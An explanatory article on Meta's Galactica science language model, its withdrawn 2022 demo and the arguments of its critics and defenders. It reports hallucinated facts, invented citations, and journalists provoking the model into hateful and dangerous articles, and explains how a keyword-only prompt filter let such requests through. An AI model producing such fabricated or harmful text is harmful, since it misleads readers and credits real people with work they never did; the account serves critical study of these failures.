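# The critics' case against Galactica, Meta's language model for science

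## What was Galactica, and what did Meta say it could do?

Galactica was a large language model for science. Meta AI, the research division of Facebook's parent company, released it on 15 November 2022 with a public demo, a website where anyone could prompt the model. Scientists tried the demo, posted outputs that were false, invented or offensive, and argued that such a system was a danger to science. Meta withdrew the demo two days after the launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November (VentureBeat, *What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023), so the dispute took place just before language models reached the general public.

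Five critics are central to the case against Galactica. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, tested the model on his own field and posted a thread that the press quoted widely. Grady Booch is a software engineer and one of the three developers of the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for software diagrams. Gary Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models. Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a well-known paper on the risks of such models. Will Douglas Heaven covered the affair for MIT Technology Review. Galactica's most prominent defender was Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, who has since left the company to start AMI Labs (Smith, 2025).

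### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are mostly words and parts of words. In training, the model predicts each token in a large body of text, its training corpus, from the tokens before it. The training process then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the correct token more probable. To write, the trained model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

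No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The model is still often right, because true statements recur in its corpus. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the model, includes an example in which the model correctly answers a prompt for Bessel's differential equation. Textbooks give that equation in nearly the same form, so the probable continuation is also the true one. For an obscure theorem or a little-known researcher, the corpus may contain only a few relevant lines, or none, but the model still has to produce a next token. It has learned the vocabulary, layout and tone of scientific prose from millions of documents, while a particular fact may appear in only two or three, so it still writes fluently when it lacks the facts.

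Hallucination is the usual word for false or invented content presented as fact, though Bender objects to the term. Readers have trouble guarding against it. Mittelstadt, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that people tend to trust language models as they would a human source, partly because the text sounds confident and reads well.

Retrieval, a partial remedy that already existed in 2022, lets a system look up documents while it answers, so it does not depend only on what its weights have absorbed. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged a "strong case" for it in future research, but they chose to test how far a model could get on its weights alone. When someone typed in a question, Galactica composed an answer from patterns it had learned from papers, without searching the papers themselves.

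### The corpus and the results

The Galactica paper starts from a real problem, which is that science produces more research than anyone can read. One preprint server alone received an average of 516 papers a day in May 2022. Search engines help people find documents, but people still have to read them and combine what they learn. Taylor and colleagues proposed that a language model could do part of that work by drafting literature reviews and encyclopedia articles, or by finding connections between distant pieces of research.

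Meta trained five versions, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, on a corpus of 106 billion tokens. About 48 million papers made up 83% of the corpus, and most of the rest was computer code, reference works, and databases of compounds and proteins. Only 1% was filtered text from the general web. General models at the time trained on 300 billion tokens or more, so the team compensated for the smaller corpus by training on it about four and a quarter times. They also added special markers for chemical formulas, protein sequences, step-by-step reasoning, and citations.

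The choice of training data was central to Galactica. Developers of other large models used text more or less as they found it; according to the Galactica paper, half of the training corpus for Google's PaLM was social media conversations. Taylor and colleagues wrote that a key question for their work was whether a model could succeed on a corpus that people had selected for quality. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) summed up the hope as high-quality data leading to high-quality output.

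Galactica did well on many tests. Meta's researchers gave the model the names of 434 well-known equations from five fields, asked for each in LaTeX (the typesetting code that scientists use for mathematics), and marked the answers by hand. The largest Galactica got 68.2% right, against 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, it scored 20.4%, against 8.8% for PaLM, which had more than four times as many parameters. The paper also reports that Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematical text, scored 33.6%.

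These were good results for 2022, though later models have done much better. Galactica outperformed its rivals, but that does not mean a scientist could rely on it. It scored 68.2% on famous equations, so it got nearly one in three wrong, and in economics it missed almost two thirds.

The paper also tested more directly whether curating the training data helped, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects that measures whether a model gives truthful answers. Galactica chose the right answer 26% of the time, against 21% for OPT, Meta's general-purpose model. Taylor and colleagues described Galactica's score as low in absolute terms and concluded that, since their corpus was curated, bad data alone could not explain why language models do poorly on this test. Curation did help with offensive content. Given pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than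 the other, Galactica favoured the more stereotyped one in 60.5% of cases, against 67.2% for GPT-3, where an unbiased model would score 50%. A cleaner corpus gives a model less abuse to imitate, but a model that learns by imitating academic writing can still produce false sentences in a good academic style.

Galactica was also close to a base model, a language model that has only been trained to predict text. The team included several hundred thousand example tasks in the training corpus so that the model could handle jobs such as question answering and summarising. They did not give Galactica the separate round of instruction training that other groups were already using, but said it would be useful follow-up work.

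### The promises and the fine print

Meta made bolder claims for the model on social media than in the paper. In the paper, Taylor and colleagues wrote that they expected language models to be "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge" and presented Galactica as a start. They also said they had used Galactica to suggest missing citations and topics to discuss in the paper, and to help write the abstract and conclusion.

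The launch announcement said the model could already summarise academic literature, solve mathematics problems, generate wiki articles, write scientific code, and annotate molecules and proteins. The website, as quoted by Ars Technica, offered visitors "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe". Its examples of what they could request included literature reviews, lecture notes and encyclopedia entries. LeCun went further, writing on Twitter that a user had only to type a text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, quoted his post and called it simply false.

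Meta warned users about the model's weaknesses. Bender and Hanna (2022) read out the website's list of limitations in *Stochastic Parrot Galactica*, an episode of their podcast on AI hype. Meta wrote there that language models can hallucinate, that nobody could guarantee truthful or reliable output even from a large model trained on high-quality data, and that such models are "often confident but wrong". According to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*, a shorter warning that outputs might be unreliable appeared under every text the demo generated. Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the technical description for developers, gave the most specific caution, that training on a high-quality academic corpus does not prevent hallucination, "especially for less popular and less cited scientific concepts". It also advised against using the model in production without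 safeguards.

So Meta had disclosed the central fault before anyone outside the company found it. But its warnings are hard to reconcile with its promises. Researchers mostly need help with the literature on unfamiliar or thinly covered subjects, where Meta itself said the model was least reliable. People who first learned of Galactica from LeCun's post saw no warning.

A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica had always been a research project, that the release had been low-key, and that the gap between people's expectations and the state of the research was too big. She said people had come to think they would use it to write their papers, and "that's not the intent". Her account fits poorly with LeCun's post on launch day and the authors' remark about how they had written their own paper, though it may well describe what the research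 team had in mind. Pineau acknowledged that Meta had "probably misjudged" the expectations and had released the model without a guide to responsible use.

### Two days, three days or 72 hours

The demo went online on Tuesday 15 November 2022. Black posted his thread on Thursday 17 November, and Meta took the demo down the same day. This happened early in the morning, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Papers with Code, the team at Meta that had built Galactica, thanked people for their feedback and announced that it had "paused the demo for now". LeCun also announced that the demo was offline, writing, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" Heaven's article followed on Friday 18 November.

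Accounts of how long the demo lasted differ, though the underlying dates do not. It launched on a Tuesday and was paused on the Thursday, two days later. Twitter builds the time of posting into each post's number, and Xu (2022), in *Galactica*, a chat thread among users of the proof-checking software Lean, kept a link to the pause notice that includes its number. The gap between launch and notice comes to about 47 hours. The figure in Heaven's headline was three days, which fits if Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday each count as a day. His article also dated LeCun's "Happy?" post to three days after the launch, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022), but the copy of LeCun's post in Stuff (2022) is dated 17 November, two days after the launch. On the podcast of 23 November, Bender said 72 hours, which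 looks like the same three days converted into hours and is about a day too long.

Meta took down only the Galactica website. The model is a set of files containing the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without Meta's help. In its pause notice, Meta said the models would remain available to researchers who wanted to study the work or reproduce the paper's results, and the files stayed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. On 18 November, Hugging Face (2022), a company that hosts AI models, switched off the box for trying Galactica on its page but left the weights in place. They were still there in July 2026, under a licence that forbids commercial use, and Meta's page for the largest version showed 701 downloads in the previous month.

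## What did users show the demo getting wrong?

Almost all the public evidence against Galactica dates from the two days the demo was online, and most of it is screenshots and pasted text that users chose to share. Some users made ordinary requests, some noticed references to papers that do not exist, and some wrote prompts to provoke bad output. LeCun's main reply was that people were misusing the tool, which is a much stronger defense against the deliberate provocations than against the other examples.

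### Ordinary requests

On launch day Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who often writes with Marcus, asked the demo for two encyclopedia articles. His *Experiment with GALACTICA* (2022) lists what was right and wrong in each.

His first prompt asked for a wiki article on an experiment to determine the gravitational constant, the number that fixes the strength of gravity. Galactica instead produced an article about Gravity Probe B, a NASA satellite that tested two predictions of general relativity. The article was right that Leonard Schiff proposed the satellite experiment and Francis Everitt led it. But it included a warning not to confuse the experiment with Gravity Probe B, which is the same experiment, and much of the biography was false. It described Schiff as a Princeton graduate student in 1960 who gained a doctorate in 1962 and became a professor at the University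 of Maryland. Schiff actually had a doctorate from MIT by 1937 and never taught at Maryland. The article also dated Everitt's doctorate eight years too late. According to the article, NASA cancelled an earlier gyroscope mission, Gravity Probe A, in 1966. But NASA launched Gravity Probe A in 1976, and it used masers, not gyroscopes.

These mistakes are hard to spot because they are plausible. Physicists do move between universities, and NASA does cancel missions to save money. Davis had to look up the details, and he could not settle one of them, the role of the Stanford physicist William Fairbank in proposing the experiment.

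The other article, on the transit of Venus, began by correctly defining it as Venus passing directly between the Earth and the Sun. But it gave 1882 as the last known transit, next to captions for pictures of the 2004 transit. It dated the first recorded transit to 362 BC, though as Davis pointed out, nobody could have observed one before the telescope was invented. It then listed about forty transit years in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, many of them consecutive. Transits come in pairs eight years apart, with more than a century between pairs, so only 1631 and 1639 in the list are correct. The list looks like a product of next-token prediction, because after a long run of years in descending order, a slightly earlier year is a probable continuation.

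Users of Lean, the proof-checking software, got an odder result. Johan Commelin typed in "Liquid Tensor Experiment", the name of a project he had led, in which mathematicians used Lean to verify a difficult theorem. The output, which he pasted into the Lean users' chat thread, described a 2007 video game for the Xbox 360. Its hero was an alien called Rex, whom players controlled through Kinect, Microsoft's motion sensor. (Microsoft did not release Kinect until 2010.)

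Commelin also asked for Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and this time the error was less obvious. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Galactica's version was that if an odd prime p divides aᵖ + bᵖ − cᵖ, then p divides a, b or c. That is a different statement, and it is false. For example, if p = 3, a = b = 2 and c = 1, the expression equals 8 + 8 − 1 = 15, which is divisible by 3, but neither 2 nor 1 is. The output was tidy and used the right sort of symbols, so a reader would have to work through the mathematics to notice the error.

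Other people who asked the demo about things they knew found similar errors. Academics writing in The Conversation asked it to explain concepts from their own fields. Its answers used the right buzzwords but got details wrong and mixed up related algorithms. The editors of the Signpost, a newspaper by and about Wikipedia's volunteers, asked for an article about the Signpost. JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues recall in *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality* that the prose was as good as a person's, but that the article wrongly described the Signpost as having once been in print. They did not save the text because they did not expect Meta to take the demo down so soon.

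### Invented references

Black also asked Galactica about subjects he knew and said, "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative." According to Vice, several of his examples were believable articles with no research behind them. Some citations gave real authors' names for papers and GitHub pages that did not exist. A real name makes an invented reference more convincing and credits someone with work they never did.

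The way Galactica handled citations made this likely. In the training corpus, Taylor and colleagues wrote each citation as the cited paper's title and an author's surname, with a special marker before and after. The model therefore learned to follow an opening marker with a title and a name, which it predicts like any other text, without looking them up. The most probable title is usually the real one for a famous paper, but for an obscure paper it may be a plausible mixture of several titles.

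The team had considered giving every paper a code of letters and digits instead of using its title. They compared the two designs using test models with 6.7 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest Galactica. Each model had to identify the paper that introduced a given machine-learning method. The table shows selected results for the design with titles, grouped by how often the paper is cited.

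| Citations of the paper | Right paper | Real but wrong paper | Invented paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 31.7% | 54.5% |
| 10 to 24 | 43.0% | 41.2% | 15.8% |
| 100 to 499 | 64.6% | 27.1% | 8.3% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

In a companion test on datasets, the model with titles did even worse on papers with a single citation, inventing 62.5% of the references and getting 1.4% right. For methods whose paper had one citation, using codes instead of titles cut the share of invented references from 54.5% to 3.5%, but 94.7% of the time the model then named a real paper that was the wrong one. Taylor and colleagues chose titles because they were more accurate overall, and noted that titles were more prone to hallucination in smaller models. Meta had therefore measured this fault before the launch, though the paper gave no matching breakdown for the largest model, which presumably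 invented fewer references.

For the largest model, the paper reports only how often the reference was right. The model named the correct source for 51.9% of 644 machine-learning methods and datasets, and for 69.1% of 110 concepts from other fields. In a third test, which was closer to real writing, the team took 1,869 passages from papers, cut each one off where a citation began, and had the model supply the reference. It matched the original authors' choice 36.6% of the time.

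When Galactica missed the expected paper, it may have named another real one, perhaps even a suitable one, rather than inventing it. Galactica also did much better than the search systems the team tried, the best of which scored 8.2% on the same passages. But a search system can only return papers in its index, so even its wrong answers are real papers.

The demo could also cite a real paper in an article that was false. One article described the "Solomonov-Russell paradox", which does not exist, as a thought experiment showing that inductive reasoning is impossible. The article starts with a box containing infinitely many coins, moves on without explanation to sums of rational numbers, and at one point gives the sum of 0.5 and 0.5 as 0.4. According to the article, Crick and Watson, who worked out the structure of DNA, introduced the paradox in 1970 in an article called "The Role of the Observer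 in Uniform Systems". The reference for this is a 1978 paper of the same title by Toffoli. That paper appears to be real. Tommaso Toffoli, a computer scientist known for his work on cellular automata, published it as a short chapter in a book on systems research. A reader who checked only whether the reference existed might then trust the rest of the article.

### Provocative prompts and the content filter

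Many of the outputs that spread furthest came from prompts with an absurd or offensive premise. When one person asked for a wiki article about bears in space, Galactica wrote about a Soviet bear named Bars who flew on Sputnik 2, according to Futurism's *Language Moron*, but the animal on that flight was a dog, Laika.

Tristan Greene, a journalist at The Next Web, got Galactica to write articles in favour of suicide, antisemitism and eating crushed glass, along with racist and homophobic texts and a faulty recipe for napalm (Greene, 2022). The article on glass recommended it as a source of "dietary silicon". Researchers do study silicon in the diet, so a reader who looked up the phrase would find real work on it. JPxG and colleagues describe a similar output, a literature review of supposed studies in which pigs that ate crushed glass gained weight and died less often.

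They also explain why a language model goes along with such requests. If someone types "Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada because", the model supplies a reason for an invasion that never happened. Likewise, given a title about the benefits of eating glass, it writes a paper listing benefits, since that is how papers with such titles continue. These outputs are poor evidence of what a scientist would get from a sensible question, but they show that Galactica could put almost any claim into the form of a scientific paper with no effort from the user.

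LeCun told Greene to read the Galactica paper's section on toxicity and bias, where the results are mostly favourable. In one test, Taylor and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from a public collection, had the model continue each one 25 times, and ran the continuations through a program that scores text for toxicity. Galactica scored well below the other models. Its output was also less stereotyped overall, though slightly worse than GPT-3's on sexual orientation (77.4% against 76.2%) and worse on age (69.0% against 64.4%).

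The toxicity results are consistent with what Greene found. Each continuation in the test was 20 tokens long, about a sentence, while Greene asked for whole articles. A calm, academic argument for a hateful conclusion may also contain few words that such a program would mark as abusive. And a model with a lower average toxicity than others can still give very bad answers to someone who is looking for them.

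Galactica's 26% on TruthfulQA, the test of truthful answers, is more relevant to the glass and the bears. The three smallest versions all scored 19%, so making the model almost a thousand times bigger raised the score by seven percentage points. The paper's appendix also gives results for Known Unknowns, a small test of whether a model recognises questions that nobody can answer. The largest Galactica scored 41.3%, the lowest of the five models compared, while the other four scored between 50% and 52.2%. This is one task out of 57, and Galactica had the best average over the whole set, so the result shouldn't be given much weight, but it is consistent with the users' posts.

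Meta had apparently put a content filter on the demo, and it worked badly. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" all returned nothing, which Vice put down to automated filtering. Greene also found AIDS blocked, yet he could get an article in favour of antisemitism. A filter would behave this way if it checked the prompt for certain words and ignored the content of the answer. Such a filter would also let through "crushed glass", which contains no suspicious word.

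The block on AIDS is especially odd in a tool for scientists, because the team had included more than 32,000 examples from an HIV drug-discovery dataset in the training corpus. The model also had less training material on social questions, because Taylor and colleagues had excluded papers in sociology, history, political science and several other fields from one of their main sources, citing concerns about quality.

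### Were the tests fair?

In an exchange with Davis, part of which The Algorithmic Bridge reported, LeCun wrote that many of the quick trials on Twitter came from people who were not using the tool for its purpose. He argued that Galactica was meant to help scientists write papers by filling in text, proposing references and building tables of results, while the author supplied the substance. He also compared it to a driving assistant in a car. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), he stressed that Galactica was a demo and not a finished product.

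Davis replied that if Meta did not want people to submit titles for wiki articles, the home page should not invite them to. LeCun asked whether screwdriver manufacturers who don't want customers to hammer nails should put spikes on the shaft and make buyers sign a licence agreement. Davis said no, but they shouldn't advertise, "Try using our screwdriver to hammer nails!"

Davis was right about his own tests. Meta advertised wiki articles at the launch, and the first example in its animation was an article on multi-head attention, a component of modern language models. The paper includes a sample article on the same topic. This was a favorable topic for the model because machine-learning papers describe multi-head attention constantly. The sample is mostly correct, but it repeats one definition nearly word for word and gives the wrong size for the mechanism's final output.

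The charge of misuse doesn't apply to the invented references either, because LeCun named proposing references as one of the uses. The charge is somewhat fair for Greene's prompts, which no scientist would type while writing a paper. Greene answered that people who want to spread misinformation would type them, and Meta had put the demo on a public website.

A year later Ross Taylor, the first author of the Galactica paper, gave his own account, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2023). Taylor wrote that a team of eight had built the model, far fewer people than other groups had at the time. They were overstretched and "lost situational awareness", and they released a demo of a base model "without checks". They had wanted a demo partly to learn what scientific questions people would ask, which would have helped with later training. Taylor complained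 that journalists had instead queried the model outside its domain, but added, "we should have known better." The team had assumed that people would take the model "warts and all" because the site had four disclaimers about hallucination.

Taylor's defence is franker than LeCun's, and it explains a good deal. Without instruction training, Galactica had not learned to question a premise or decline a request. Taylor presumably meant checks on the answers, since the demo did block some prompts. But Gravity Probe B and Fermat's Last Theorem, unlike bears in space, are not "outside its domain" for a science model.

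A better objection than LeCun's or Taylor's is that the posts give no error rate. People share outputs that are funny or alarming, and few would post a correct paragraph on photosynthesis. Ars Technica noted that some users had found the demo promising and useful, but their results did not circulate as widely. Black's "in all cases" refers to a few experiments in areas he knew. Davis is more informative because he reported what was right as well as what was wrong, but he tested only two articles. To estimate a rate, someone would have to choose the prompts in advance and mark every answer, as Meta's researchers did with equations and citations. They published samples of encyclopedia articles, literature reviews and lecture notes but no such count, so Meta could not say how often the documents it was advertising were correct.

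## What did Black, Booch, Marcus, Bender and Heaven each argue?

Black worried about where Galactica's text would end up, Marcus about how it mixed truth with falsehood, and Bender about using a language model for science at all. Most of the critics' arguments did not depend on how often Galactica was wrong. Except for Heaven, they argued largely in short posts on Twitter, so they often stated a conclusion without giving all of their reasoning.

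### Black: false papers that spread

Black wrote in his thread that Galactica "generates text that's grammatical and feels real", and he predicted that this text would "slip into real scientific submissions". It would be wrong or biased, but realistic and therefore hard to detect. Scientists would then read it, and it would "influence how people think", as JPxG and colleagues quote him.

Black expected invented references to spread in a similar way. AI Business describes two of his examples. When Black asked how to estimate a realistic 3D avatar of a clothed person from one image or video, Galactica produced a non-existent paper and GitHub repository and credited them to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta's Reality Labs. It also wrote an abstract for a non-existent paper attributed to Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google. Black predicted that both men would get citations for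 papers they had never written, and that real papers would then cite the fakes. "What a mess this will be," he wrote. An author who copies a reference from someone else's list without looking it up would pass the error on.

Black called the result "deep scientific fakes". His prediction rested on a simpler objection, that "grammatical science writing is not the same as doing science". Galactica reproduced the statistical properties of scientific prose, but nobody had done the experiments or the reasoning that the prose described.

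Black didn't think a warning about hallucination was enough. According to The Decoder, he wrote that Pandora's box was open and that nobody could "stuff the text back in". The warning on Meta's website could protect the person typing the prompt, but Black was worried about later readers. Someone could paste an output into a manuscript without the warning, and the manuscript's readers wouldn't see it.

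LeCun answered that scientists are harder to fool than this. In a reply that Greene reproduced, he wrote that the literal job of academics and journalists is to seek the truth and avoid being fooled. Greene responded that he could not write information as fast as an AI could output misinformation. Relying on peer review, the checking of papers by other scientists before publication, is also a problem because reviewers generally assume that the authors did what they say they did. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who wrote *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work*, agreed with a reader that peer review is not designed to catch faked research.

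Black's argument is weaker when it moves from text generated on the website to papers submitted to journals. A person would have to submit Galactica's text, either dishonestly or without checking it, and Black's trials were evidence about the model's output, not about how scientists would behave. He was right that a fake would be hard to spot, but in November 2022 he could only guess how many people would submit one.

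Black called Galactica an interesting research project but thought it was no use for scientific work, even as a writing aid. He advised people who wanted to do science to "stick with Wikipedia".

### Booch and the predictive keyboard

In a single post, Booch called Galactica "little more than statistical nonsense at scale" and described it as dangerous and unethical. He did not explain why he considered it unethical, so the post is better known for LeCun's reply than for its argument.

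LeCun replied to Booch, "Oh come on Grady!" and asked whether Booch's predictive keyboard was dangerous and unethical too. He asked the same about GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and about automatic emergency braking, which does not drive the car by itself. His point was that a tool can be useful without doing the whole job. Bender and Hanna read the reply aloud on their podcast.

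LeCun developed the comparison in the comments under Gelman's post, describing Galactica as "a super predictive keyboard" that predicts what an author is likely to type next, including references, tables of results and formulas. Gelman replied that LeCun's launch-day post had given him the impression that Galactica generated the whole paper. He guessed that the critics worried about people running it on autopilot and producing content that others might believe.

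Bender and Hanna went through LeCun's examples. Someone using a predictive keyboard looks at each word as it appears, Bender said, and notices when it is wrong. Copilot may well be dangerous because it can insert bugs that are hard to detect, and Hanna added that it was already the subject of a lawsuit over the code it was trained on. Regulators can test whether automatic braking works. Bender also argued that Meta could not present Galactica as a system for writing scientific papers and then dismiss criticism because it was only a first step, and she asked what that first step was useful for.

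The keyboard analogy is reasonable for some uses and poor for others. A person writing a sentence already knows what they want it to say, so they can quickly reject a wrong suggestion. Reference suggestions could work the same way if the author looks up every one. But the demo also generated whole articles from a title. People who request an article usually want to learn something they don't know, so they have no intended sentence to compare the output with.

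The braking example has a different weakness. Engineers can measure how well emergency braking does its small job, but Meta had no comparable measurement for the longer documents it advertised.

### Marcus: truth and falsehood in one text

In *A Few Words About Bullshit* (2022), Marcus responded to Galactica outputs that other people had sent or posted. The AI researcher David Chapman had used Galactica to generate the article about bears in space, and Marcus's friend Andrew Sundstrom supplied many more examples. Marcus called the outputs "pitch perfect and utterly bogus imitations of science and math". He wrote that Galactica "prevaricates", like every other large language model he had seen. He also wrote that high school students would use it to fool their teachers and that everyone else should be terrified.

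Marcus's main concern was that Galactica mixed truth with falsehood. His post opens with a remark by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter about blending good food with dog excrement so that nobody can separate the two. Marcus then asked whether AI now amounted to blending truth with "bullshit so finely we can no longer recognize the difference". A text that combines a correct definition with several invented dates, as Davis's article on Gravity Probe B did, is harder to reject than one that is wrong throughout.

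According to The Decoder, Marcus estimated that 85% of a Wikipedia-style article Galactica generated about him was incorrect, though plausibly phrased. He was well placed to judge the facts of his own life, but he was assessing a single article, so his estimate does not show that 85% of Galactica's output was wrong. Such a percentage also depends on how the text is divided into claims.

Marcus's more useful complaint was that Galactica couldn't look up such information online, as he said a "decent AI system" could. This was fair, since Meta had chosen to leave retrieval out. Retrieval would probably have helped a lot with a biography of Marcus, because the correct facts were easy to find. It would have helped less with subjects on which little information exists. A system with retrieval also has to choose a suitable source and report it accurately.

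Marcus wrote that unless somebody stopped Galactica, it would be the "tipping point in a gigantic increase in the flow of misinformation", and he called it an "epochal event". That fits poorly with his remark that Galactica behaved like every other language model he had seen. It differed from the others in its scientific style, its free website and its weights, which anyone could download.

In his comments to Gelman, LeCun did not answer Marcus's point about checking facts. He said that some of the loudest critics had a history of trolling his posts to get attention, and that he avoided engaging with them. On Twitter, he had approvingly linked to someone who told Marcus that the demo was perhaps gone because "people like you" had abused and misrepresented the model. Gelman responded that Meta, not Marcus, had taken the demo down.

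### Bender: the form of research without its content

Bender's objection is the most fundamental, because it applies to any program that works like Galactica. She wrote that language models have no access to truth, or to anything beyond "information about the distribution of word forms in their training data". A word form is the word as a string of characters, apart from its meaning. She explains this distinction in the Weights & Biases interview *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*. The distribution is the pattern of which forms appear near which others.

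From this she concluded that Meta was "mistaking the form of research output for the content of research output". A paper reports work that somebody did, such as an experiment or a proof. Hanna gave the example of a study of lifetime earnings. A model could fill a regression table, which shows how strongly various factors predict earnings, with random numbers. The table would look right but have no data behind it. A researcher would have to check every number, so Hanna asked why a researcher wouldn't just start from scratch.

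Bender had been making versions of this argument for years. In slides from a talk, Bender (2024) recalls that she started to see repeated claims that language models "understand" after Google released its model BERT in 2018. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at patterns taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the people itself. It handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks that person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

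Her paper with Chirag Shah, *Situating Search* (2022), applied this to finding information, in response to proposals from Google to use language models for search. Shah and Bender described looking for information as "a socially and contextually situated activity", which a search system should not reduce to matching and generating text. With a list of results, people can see who wrote each page, compare pages and perhaps change their question. With a single fluent answer they lose most of this, even if the answer is right. Bender repeated both objections on Mastodon after ChatGPT came out. She wrote that language models are unfit for accessing knowledge because they are designed to make things up and because they "don't support information literacy".

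*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Emily Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and others, gave the argument its best-known image, the stochastic parrot. A parrot repeats words without meaning them, and "stochastic" means that chance is involved. The paper describes a language model as stitching words together according to how probable they are, while the reader supplies the meaning.

Bender also dislikes the word "hallucination". She said that it suggests the model perceives things, and that it makes light of a symptom of serious mental illness. She also objects because, according to her theory, a language model is always making things up, and sometimes the result matches the world. She therefore thought it strange to measure how often Galactica was right.

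That last step goes too far. Galactica recalled more than two thirds of the famous equations in Meta's test, which luck can't explain. The distribution of words in millions of papers carries a lot of information about the world, because people wrote the papers to describe it. An octopus that had read enough about bears might give decent advice without ever having seen one. Bender's argument is a good reason to expect errors, and she called Galactica's behaviour "entirely predictable". But the argument doesn't show how many errors to expect or whether a better model would make fewer, and a scientist deciding whether to use a tool needs to know both.

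#### Would it help a tired author?

Her practical objection is easier to test. As criticism grew, LeCun compared Galactica to driving assistance, saying it would not write papers automatically but would "greatly reduce your cognitive load while you write them". This claim was more modest than the one in his launch-day post.

Bender asked whether Meta had done any user studies. She wondered whether someone writing in their second language, tired and close to a deadline, could tell if the generated text matched what they meant. The driving analogy is weakest here, because an author saves effort only if checking the text is less work than writing it, and the people who would most like help may be the least able to check. Meta had tested the model's answers, but those tests don't measure how well people write with it.

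Jill Walker Rettberg, a humanities researcher, tried the demo after seeing LeCun's claim and described the result on her blog, jilltxt. She got falsehoods, clichés and no references, and did not expect it to help her write. She noted that this was an unfavourable test because Meta had not trained the model on humanities research. But she also found the prose so bland that a reader might get bored and fail to check it, which supports Bender's worry.

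#### Why the alarm came late

Bender thought Black made some good points, but his thread frustrated her. She felt that she and her co-authors had already given this warning in *Stochastic Parrots*, and she asked why people were so worked up now. She thought some people had not been alarmed while the harm fell on others, and "once science is impacted then then it's real to them". Hanna mentioned a Palestinian man whom Israeli authorities detained after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into a threat.

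Bender went back to *Stochastic Parrots* and found that its section on harms dealt with toxic language and the reproduction of oppression. It did not cover fake scientific text, partly because "that wasn't on our radar". The paper had described the mechanism, but Black and others were adding a consequence that it had missed.

Bender also searched the Galactica paper for her name and reported that it cited none of her three papers. She had heard, but had not checked, that the team had used Galactica to find papers to cite, and she suggested that this might explain the omission. The team did say that they had used it to suggest missing citations, but it is not known whether that is why they left out her work.

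### Heaven: limits the companies already knew

Heaven's article, *Why Meta's latest large language model survived only three days online* (2022), extended the criticism of Galactica to the big technology companies, which he wrote had a "blind spot" about the limits of language models. A large body of research had described how such models reproduce prejudice and state falsehoods as fact, but in his view Meta, Google and other companies had "failed to take it seriously". Google had been promoting its own language models, such as LaMDA, as a way to look up information.

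Heaven called Galactica "a mindless bot that cannot tell fact from fiction". His technical case was close to Bender's and relied partly on Shah, her co-author. He also quoted Black, and credited Marcus's post with the phrase "a superlative feat of statistics". His article brought the critics to a much larger audience, but it does not independently confirm what they said. He explained clearly why the funniest outputs were not the most worrying. Anyone can spot the fiction in an article about space bears, he wrote, while fiction is harder to spot on a subject the reader doesn't know much about.

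Meta had disclosed the problem itself and released the demo anyway, so Heaven's term "blind spot" doesn't quite fit the company's failure. He is more convincing when he says the blame did not belong only to Meta's marketing team, since LeCun himself had made the boldest promise.

LeCun wrote in the comments on Gelman's post that Meta had put the demo online so that people could find weaknesses and give feedback. He said the team that built it was so distraught by the reaction that they took it down themselves, without an order from management or public relations. He found some of the criticism informative but thought some critics had overestimated the risks and undervalued the benefits. He also felt compelled to defend his colleagues against accusations of unethical behaviour.

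### What was actually at fault?

The critics agreed that Galactica produced convincing falsehoods, but they disagreed about the cause and implied different remedies. Bender blamed the use of a language model to access knowledge. Marcus was nearly as harsh, and The Algorithmic Bridge quoted him calling such models "fundamentally ill-equipped" for this kind of task. But his complaint about checking implies that a different design could do better. A version of Galactica that looked up its facts would have answered part of his criticism, but Bender would still object that people were reading one generated answer instead of judging the sources for themselves.

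Other commentators put more of the blame on the marketing. The Algorithmic Bridge counted 34 uses of the word "reasoning" in the Galactica paper and argued that the model did no reasoning. It compared Meta to engineers who build a perfectly good plane and then say it can fly to the Moon. Janelle Shane similarly wrote on her blog, AI Weirdness, that the problem was not specifically that Galactica didn't work, but that Meta had been touting it as if it did. Meta could have avoided much of this criticism by making more modest claims, but that would have done little to address Black's, because false text can end up in a journal however honestly a company describes the program that wrote it.

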